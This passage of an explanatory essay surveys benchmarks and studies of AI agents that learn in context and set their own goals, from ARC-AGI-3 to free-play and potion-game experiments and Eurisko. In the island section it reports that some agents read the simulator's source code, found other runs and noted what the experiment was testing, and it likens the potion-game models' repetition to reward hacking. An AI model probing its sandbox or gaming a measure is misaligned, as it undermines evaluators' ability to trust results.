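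A realistic example is translation into Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences into the input of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) traced nearly all of the benefit to the translated sentences and very little to the grammatical explanations. The model must have learned the vocabulary from its input, but it could already translate between other languages. Most in-context learning probably combines a familiar kind of task with unfamiliar details in this way.

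### An agent that experiments

The examples in a prompt come from someone who knows the task, but an agent in an unfamiliar place has to collect its own evidence. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA (short for "adaptive agent") to do this, which Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

AdA moves around simulated three-dimensional rooms full of coloured objects. A generator can produce a vast number of tasks by varying the room, the goal and the rules for what happens when objects touch. AdA receives the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. In one task it has to hold a black cube, which it must first create by bringing the right pair of objects together. If it chooses the wrong pair, both objects are destroyed.

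AdA gets several trials at each task. The room resets between trials, but AdA's memory does not. Training maximizes the total reward over all K trials, averaged over tasks:

J(θ) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K]

This rewards a failed experiment if it helps later. Suppose one of three pairs of objects makes the cube, and each of five trials allows one attempt. An agent that guesses at random succeeds 1.7 times on average. An agent that remembers which pairs have failed finds the right pair on its first, second or third attempt and then repeats it, so it succeeds five, four or three times, an average of four. Training therefore pushes the weights towards a policy that tries things, remembers the results and uses them. An automatic curriculum also picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage.

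AdA improved on held-out tasks over a handful of trials, with its weights fixed, at about the same rate as human players. Performance rose with the size of the network, the length of its memory and the variety of training tasks. Its range is still limited because all the rooms, objects and types of rule come from one generator, and like DQN, it could not caption a photograph.

### Agents for commercial games

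DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, works in a much wider variety of environments. It is built on Google's language model Gemini and plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Users give it instructions in ordinary language, and it can discuss its plan. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 had closed much of the gap between the first SIMA and human players, and that it could follow instructions in games it had not been trained on, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*. It still had trouble with long tasks, partly because it kept only a short memory of what it had done. SIMA 2 can also improve by practising in a new game, but this requires further training, which changes its weights.

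Other developers have built similar agents. ByteDance's Lumine (2025) learned to play *Genshin Impact* and then completed missions lasting an hour or more in two other role-playing games without fine-tuning. NVIDIA's NitroGen (2025) trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. By the summer of 2026, general-purpose models could finish some long games too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*.

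However, commercial games are a poor test of learning from scratch. The web is full of guides to Pokémon, and new role-playing games have health bars, quests and shops like older ones.

### Games with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, designed a set of games to avoid this problem. In its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles test in-context learning from examples and reflect Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest test, describes 135 small games that come without examples, rules or a stated objective.

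A player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction. The designers used only ideas they expected everyone to share, such as that objects persist, bounce or fit inside one another. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

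The foundation lists four abilities that the games require:

- *Exploration* is getting information by acting, since the game volunteers none.
- *Modelling* is turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- *Goal-setting* is working out which future states to aim for.
- *Planning and execution* is finding a route to such a state and changing course when something unexpected happens.

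The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private, for testing models over the internet, and another 55 fully private, for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones.

### The human baseline and the score

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to test the games in San Francisco. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, with a median time of 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all.

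A player's score depends on the number of actions it takes. For each level, the baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Because the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions is squared, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Blind trial and error therefore earns almost no credit. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the overall score. The paper's text applies this cap to the level's score, limiting it to 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which allows 132%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

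Later levels carry more weight. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its score for the game is

E = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l , Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l·Sₗ / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l )

Suppose an agent completes three of a game's five levels, matching the baseline on the first and taking twice as many actions on the other two. The weights of all five levels add up to 15, so its score for the game is (1×1 + 2×0.25 + 3×0.25)/15, or 15%. A perfect score on those three levels would earn only 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

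The rules changed slightly after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten players and that exceeding human efficiency earned no extra credit. The change makes little difference to the early results, which were very poor under both versions.

### Under 1%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, even the best model scored below 1%. In the April version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 recordings of their play to find out why they scored so low. AI coding tools did the first pass of the analysis, and a person checked the findings.

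The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never inferred that it had to combine the two actions to reproduce the pattern.

Another error was to mistake the game for a familiar one. The models tried to interpret what they saw as *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* or *Breakout*, and wasted actions on moves that would make sense in those games. This is a failure of task recognition, in which the model mistakes the examples for a task from training and performs that task instead.

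Models also won levels without working out the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but the level could be won despite the mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus concluded that it should click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. ARC Prize found that Opus settled too quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but failed to commit to it.

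### From 8% to 100% in four months

Scores then rose very quickly. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto puts the next Claude model, Opus 4.8, at 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the model each new grid and carries out its chosen action. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

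ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares Astra's play with people's. In a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes people who failed to complete the level, so it is harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it succeeded. Instead, leading models tended either to fail a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as a person.

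Astra kept what it learned in its notes, since its weights did not change. It invented a shorthand for each game to record which button controlled which part, where it was on the screen, and which moves it had yet to make. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. If the notes and the history of the game were deleted, Astra would have to start again, even with the same weights.

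The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

The strongest later models came close to Astra's 99.9%, and one passed it. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. *Results* does not name the harness, while Faisal gives scores under both harnesses for some models. The higher scores match those from the reasoning-preserving harness wherever the two sources can be compared.

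| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November but 2.55% on the games. Working out a rule from examples someone else has chosen is evidently much easier than finding the evidence yourself.

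Later models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect recognition of familiar kinds of games rather than learning, because the format was public from March and developers could have trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre. The foundation suspects something similar happened with its own older tests, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it.

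Even so, familiarity with the genre can't fully explain the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The scored games are private and differ from the public ones, so a model that knew only what such games are generally like would still have to work out the rules of each. But the Witness result is a reason to doubt that this skill extends as far as the scores suggest.

### Whether a better harness is redesign

The same weights can score 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around them, called the harness. If the harness is part of the system, someone who improves it has changed the system, and this may be the sort of redesign Yampolskiy had in mind.

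Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness with three public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the score stayed at 0%. Opus evidently could read the grid and play well with the right strategy, but people had supplied much of that strategy, and it did not carry over.

Other harnesses supply a method instead of a strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues didn't tell models the rules of any game. They had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99% with this harness, though only on the easier public games, and with a second attempt wherever the first scored below 80%. The harness needs no changes between games, but it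 was designed for games of this kind and would probably help little with an unrelated task such as sorting mail.

The harness behind Astra's 99.9%, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the Provider Adapter, is even more general. The standard harness passes on only the notes that a model chooses to write down, and discards the model's private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, using features that the model's developer already offers to customers for any purpose. OpenAI had argued for this approach in July, when it showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game. No model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

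The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, compared with 7.8% officially. The two scores probably come from different games, since OpenAI said Sol's score had tripled, which fits the 13.3% that Zeng and colleagues give for Sol on the public set. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair.

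His distinction is also sensible for redesign, which depends on whether people have to change the harness when the task changes. The Provider Adapter stays the same from game to game, so switching games with it involves no redesign. The foundation still holds that a truly general AI should manage with the standard harness, and it now reports both scores. No model had reached human level on the standard harness by early December 2026.

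Models can also do some of this engineering themselves. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve mazes in one game, then wrote others to handle combat and patrolling guards. An engineer who did that between levels would be redesigning the system, but here people provided only a place to run code, and the model decided what to build.

### Inferring a goal and choosing one

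ARC-AGI-3 withholds more from the player than the earlier tests of switching tasks did:

| Setting | Rules | What counts as success | Who decided what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General game playing | Stated | Stated | The competition's organizers |
| AdA's simulated rooms | Partly or wholly hidden | Stated | DeepMind's task generator |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Hidden | Hidden | The game's designers |

Every game has a winning condition that its designers wrote into the code before any model played it, so an agent has to infer the goal. Choosing a goal would mean deciding what to aim for when more than one answer was open. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that an agent must discover what winning looks like, which is more accurate than the foundation's occasional descriptions of this as a test of whether agents can choose their goals. A post about its competition refers to "the ability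 to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear", and the paper mentions an agent's "own intrinsic drive".

The foundation's instructions to the models at launch began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," so the models do not have to choose that goal themselves. A model that works out that winning means matching a pattern has filled in the details of a goal it was given. It does choose subgoals along the way, such as pressing an unfamiliar key to see what happens, and drops them when they stop being useful, but the instruction to win stays in place throughout.

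A model that understood how to win but chose its own goal instead, such as arranging the coloured blocks in a pleasing way, would score 0%, the same as a model that understood nothing.

Something similar happened with the human testers. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, and a few raced through the games, abandoning hard ones to look for easy ones. The foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the payments and excluded their sessions. But these testers may have understood what counted as winning each game and cared more about earning the $5 payments.

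The foundation does not claim that Astra's result amounts to general intelligence. It points out that the games are small and predictable, with fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world. Faisal reports that the foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. The foundation would still decide what counts as a good idea, whereas an agent given no goal would first have to find something worth doing.

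## Agents that set their own tasks

All the systems described so far worked towards a standard of success that someone else had fixed, even when a game hid that standard from the player. An autotelic agent, which generates its own goals, sets some of its own standards. Colas, Karch and colleagues proposed the word, from the Greek for "self" and "end", in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Many early examples were robots practising simple movements. Newer ones use language models, which can propose almost any task that words can describe.

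### The parts of a self-directed learner

A self-directed learner has to produce its own rewards instead of receiving them from outside, and it needs four parts to do this:

- A goal generator proposes something to aim for.
- A test of success measures whether the agent has got there.
- A goal-conditioned policy chooses actions using both the current situation and the current goal.
- A practice rule decides which goal to work on next.

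Colas and colleagues write a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact description of the goal and R_g tests whether the goal has been met. For a robot arm, z_g might be a point on a table, and R_g might check whether a cube is close enough to that point. The policy takes z_g as an input, so the same weights can work for every point on the table, much as a language model uses the same weights for every task a user describes.

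Having many goals also lets an agent learn from its failures. If the arm pushes a cube towards one corner and the cube ends up in another, the failed attempt is still an example of how to reach the second corner. The agent can relabel the attempt with the goal it achieved and train on that.

The practice rule is harder to design. A simple form of curiosity rewards an agent for encountering things it predicts badly, but such an agent could watch television static forever, since static never becomes predictable. Another approach rewards *learning progress*, the rate at which the agent improves. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed versions of this idea in 1991, and Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer developed it for robots in the 2000s. Researchers call both kinds of reward intrinsic motivation because they come from the agent's own learning instead of an outside task.

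### Learning progress for three goals

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. The arm had four kinds of goal: to reach a point, push a cube, pick a cube up and place it somewhere, and stack one cube on the other. In a tenth of its attempts, the agent tested itself on a randomly chosen kind of goal. Its competence at goal type i, written Cᵢ, is its success rate over the last l of these tests. Learning progress is the change since the l tests before:

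LPᵢ = Cᵢ(now) − Cᵢ(l tests ago)

With N types of goal, the agent practises type i with probability

pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ |LPⱼ|

The constant ε is the share of practice that the agent spreads evenly over all the goals. Suppose l is 10, ε is 0.3, and there are three types of goal:

| Goal | Earlier 10 tests | Latest 10 tests | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 10 successes | 10 successes | 0 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0 = 10% |
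| Improving | 3 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 80% |
| Hopeless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0 = 10% |

The mastered and hopeless goals get equally little attention because more practice wouldn't change the results. The random share still matters because a goal that is hopeless now may become possible once the arm has learned something else.

The bars around LP denote its absolute value, so losing skill at a goal raises that goal's share as much as gaining it. If the agent starts to forget the mastered goal and succeeds in only 8 of the next 10 tests, while the other two goals show the same progress as before, the mastered goal's learning progress is −0.2. Its share then rises to 33%, and the improving goal's falls to 57%. The agent therefore goes back to practise skills it is losing, which partly counters the forgetting that affects networks trained on one task after another. In tests, agents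 using this rule handled forgetting, impossible goals such as moving a cube that was out of reach, and changes to the robot's body better than agents that chose goals at random.

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that learning progress is awkward to measure because the agent has to spend time testing itself. Short tests are also noisy. An agent stuck at a 50% success rate will often succeed two more or two fewer times in one set of ten tests than in the last, and the rule will count this chance difference as progress.

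*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes agents of this kind that built on easier skills to learn to use one tool to operate another, although nobody had given them that goal. In 2009, transfer learning researchers said that a fully autonomous agent would need to choose its own useful practice tasks. The 2017 agents partly meet that requirement.

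The CURIOUS agent only chose among goals that people had written. Its designers defined the four types, wrote a test for each and supplied the learning-progress formula. The agent could choose to practise stacking, for example, but could not create a new type of goal.

### Goals written by a language model

A language model can choose an agent's goals in place of the fixed list. *Voyager* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind, which played the building and survival game *Minecraft*. Its software regularly sent a language model a report on the player's surroundings, health, equipment, and completed and failed tasks, and asked for the next task. The agent stored the skills it learned as reusable code.

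Voyager's prompt asked the model to take "my current learning progress" into account, which the model could judge from lists of completed and failed tasks rather than calculate with a formula. People also wrote the agent's highest goal into the prompt. That goal was to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible and become the world's best *Minecraft* player, and individual tasks were subgoals of it.

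*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a similar idea to train the model itself. A language model writes programming problems, solves them, and learns from the results by reinforcement learning, with no problems written by people. Suppose it writes a program that doubles every number in a list and drops the smallest result. Given the input 3, 1, 4, the program returns 6, 8. The program, input and output provide three kinds of problem:

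- *Deduction* gives the program and the input and asks for the output.
- *Abduction* gives the program and the output and asks for an input that would produce it.
- *Induction* gives several inputs with their outputs and asks for the program.

Before accepting a new deduction or abduction problem, the training software runs its program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same output each time. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so the model does not have to mark its own work. This is a kind of self-play in which the model sets the problems as well as solving them. People still chose the three kinds of problem and the rule that running the code determines what is correct, so the model could not set itself other kinds of task, such as writing poetry.

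### Language models with nothing to do

Two studies in 2025 examined what language models do when nobody gives them a task. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of files, a long-term memory and an instruction to propose tasks for itself. It solved its tasks well but chose them unimaginatively. Over many runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs to recognize square numbers, all common exercises in the text that such models train on. It explored its folder only when encouraged to in the prompt, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. Sometimes it failed to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one in the next run.

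In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six larger models three times each and told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's final message in each cycle became its starting point in the next. The agents could save memories and send messages to a human operator, but they had no world to act in and could not run code.

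Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, designed a search algorithm based on a repellent "negative pheromone", wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code without running it. In four runs, the agent ran experiments on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven, the agent turned to philosophy, usually about its own nature.

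The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 always produced projects, Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophized, and Grok 4 did each of the three once. Szeider attributes such tendencies to training. But he ran each model only three times, and he set the randomness of the models' output close to zero, which would make the runs more alike. The operator's replies also steered some runs. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator told it that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it.

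### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran 13 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, for 30 hours each on separate, identical copies of a simulated island. The island had platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received written descriptions of its surroundings but no score, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

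Each session started with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the software prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the agent's conversation, but the agent kept its files, which included a diary and notes on what it had learned. Another file described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring.

The agents built towers, drew patterns with the cubes, climbed, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point. One spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. Another drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents also rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

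These agents also set standards for the activities they choose. One agent, which nobody had asked to juggle, recorded 50 cycles of juggling two blocks. It then noticed that the 50 cycles had taken only 2.4 seconds, although a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. Nobody else would have known that the record was false, but the agent cancelled it and tried again under a stricter rule.

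To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four goals, one at a time, with an hour per goal. They compared the results with those of 13 new agents that had the same model but empty notes.

| Assigned goal | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
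| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall; every agent beat 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent had to know that the rock produces new cubes when it hits something hard enough, a feature the designers had hidden for agents to find. Nearly all the experienced agents had found it. One new agent also discovered it during the test, after it had built two towers, decided that this was the maximum, and started playing with the rock.

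Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump picks up the speed of the jump and flies much higher. The designers didn't know about this rule. The AI tool that helped write the simulator had added it without being asked.

The model's weights never changed, so any learning had to be in the files. Cloos and colleagues tested this by deleting every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and comparing it with an intact copy, with five runs of each on every goal:

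- Without its notes on making cubes, one agent's average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on the other goals did not change.
- Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, another took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to placing them by hand.
- A third agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing was better. Its towers got taller when the researchers deleted this.

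False notes could do lasting damage because the agents worked alone, with no one to correct them. The agent that drew 25 figures had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours.

The experiment gives good evidence that agents can learn reusable skills from activities they choose themselves. It does not show that free play teaches more than assigned practice, because no group spent 30 hours on assigned exercises. The deletions also involved only three agents, which the researchers selected.

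### Taking away the curious character

To test whether the agents explored because they were described as curious in a file, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities.

Five runs could easily miss a moderate effect, and the agents still received messages telling them to keep doing whatever they wanted. But results from other models support the same conclusion. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 received the full description of a curious character and did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The description was therefore not enough to produce varied play in those models, and Claude Opus 4.7 seems not to have needed it.

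The results may be partly due to the harness. In early trials, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers introduced the hourly resets. They also had to seal off the simulator, because some agents had read its source code, found other runs and begun writing notes about what the experiment was testing.

### Six potions

A second study of self-chosen goals, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026), reached a much less favorable conclusion. It compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. Each of the six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After a short practice, players made 144 attempts, each time choosing a potion, picking the ingredients and learning whether it had worked. Players then took a surprise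 test on all six recipes. People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, so any effort to do so was largely intrinsically motivated.

The researchers measured the variety of each player's choices by their entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attempts spent on potion i. A player who always chooses the same potion scores 0, and one who divides the attempts equally scores ln 6, or about 1.79. Each model played 50 times.

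| Player | Success while choosing freely | Success in the surprise test | Chose the same potion as last time | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 and Qwen typically found one recipe and made it again and again. They succeeded more often than people, but on the test they scored little better than the 17% or so expected of a player who knows one recipe in six. In all 50 of its games, Claude most often chose the first potion on the list, which it hardly ever managed to make. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate people, switched potions often but learned little. Only Gemini learned nearly every recipe. It explored, and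 it sometimes rehearsed the recipes in a cycle, as people did.

People also differed more from one another in what they learned, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points in their test scores, compared with 12 or less for each model. But success during free choice varied more between games for GPT-5 and Qwen than between people, presumably because the model found no recipe to repeat in some games.

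Asking models to reason step by step, or to act like a student in a psychology study, made little difference overall. When GPT-5.4 played the game on a website like the one people had used, it tended to repeat its choices whether or not they worked, so the text format was not the only problem.

### Why play in one place and repetition in the other?

Differences between the models can't fully explain the contrast, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies. In the potion game, it played about as rigidly as possible. On the island, 13 Sonnet agents ran for 10 hours and showed the same kinds of play as Opus 4.7, though less of it. Some difference between the two study designs must also have mattered, and there are several candidates.

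The potion game told players after every attempt whether they had succeeded, so a model that interpreted its task as filling flasks had good reason to repeat a recipe that worked. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system exploits a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. But learning all six recipes wasn't part of the instructions, so GPT-5 may have done well at the task as it interpreted it. People seem to have taken the same game as an invitation to find out how everything worked. That feedback can't explain Claude's behaviour in the potion game, since Claude kept choosing a potion it couldn't make. The island gave agents no score to secure.

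The form of the answers may also have mattered. In the potion game, a model saw a numbered list and replied with a number, so habits such as picking the first item could easily affect its choice. An island agent had to say what it would do next, and it could plan, write programs and consult notes on what it had already tried. The instructions for those notes encouraged it to record techniques and correct mistakes. Nachkov and colleagues likewise got the most varied tasks from their small model when they had it record each task with its actions and outcome.

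The studies also differ in that Molinaro and colleagues compared models with people, while the island study had no human participants. Opus 4.7's activities seem varied compared with GPT-5.5's, but they might have seemed repetitive compared with those of a group of people. A language model also sorted the activities into types, though the scores on the four assigned goals do not depend on that sorting.

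Researchers could test the feedback explanation directly by changing one feature at a time. They could award points for towers on the island and see whether the agents stopped playing, or remove the success messages from the potion game and see whether the models began to explore. Until someone does this, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Whose goals are they?

The main objection to calling any of these goals the agent's own is that people supplied whatever produced them. Nachkov and colleagues accept this about their own agent, and write that the implementation or system prompt always constrains such an agent's immediate goals, however vague the prompt is. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes current agents as dependent on outside instructions and unable to maintain goals by themselves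 over long periods.

| System | What people supplied | What the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| CURIOUS | Four types of goal, a test for each and the practice rule | Which type to practise |
| Voyager | A highest goal and guidelines for good tasks | The next task |
| Absolute Zero | Three types of problem and a way to check answers | The problems |
| Potion game | Six potions and a verdict on each attempt | Which potion to attempt |
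| Island | The world, the memory files, prompts to continue and usually a curious character | Activities, rules and standards of success |

The objection is right about every row in the table, but the last column still varies a great deal. The island agents also kept up their goals better than Akinrele and colleagues' description would suggest. One returned to juggling session after session, with more objects and harder rules each time, although it relied on its files to remember that it juggled.

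One reply to the objection is that people don't choose their curiosity either. Colas and colleagues describe human intrinsic motivation as a set of brain processes that drive people to explore for the sake of novelty, surprise or learning progress. A child who spends an afternoon damming a stream didn't choose those processes, yet the dam is still her project. If an inherited drive doesn't disqualify her goal, a drive that came from training shouldn't automatically disqualify an agent's. The runs without the curious character support this reply, because their tendency to explore seems to have come mainly from the model's weights rather than from a description someone had just written.

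The reply works for the tasks an agent sets itself, but it leaves open how those tasks rank against other goals. A child told to come in for dinner may refuse to leave her dam. But when Cloos and colleagues replaced "Begin" with a one-sentence instruction to build towers, agents that had spent 30 hours on hundreds of tasks of their own choosing started building towers, so the instruction took priority over the tasks they had set themselves.

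## Systems that rewrite their own weights or code

The island agents chose what to do, but they could not change the model's weights or the software around it. Some systems can change one or the other, which complicates Yampolskiy's test because he seems to have assumed that human engineers would do any redesigning. When a program does the engineering, people have less to do, but they have usually still had to supply the test for deciding which changes to keep.

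### Eurisko

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for new mathematical concepts by making small changes to pieces of code. AM eventually stalled because its heuristics did not suit the new fields it reached, and it could not invent better ones. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, explains that he couldn't simply apply AM's method to its own heuristics, because a small change to a heuristic nearly always gave a useless one, while a small change to the code for a mathematical concept often gave another sensible concept.

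For AM's successor, Eurisko, he designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for details such as when to use it, what it does and how much it is worth. Changing one slot usually produced a rule that still made sense. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so its heuristics could modify one another.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game. Eurisko then simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules for the next round. Most players in the 1981 national tournament entered fleets of about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organizers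 changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Eurisko could even edit the loop that chose its next topic, task and heuristic, but whenever it did, it introduced bugs. It also depended on Lenat's judgment, which it could not edit. During its 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the program about every 12 hours, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win. Eurisko did less well at inventing heuristics for mathematics, where it found 11 valuable ones in about 500 hours but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

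### The Gödel machine

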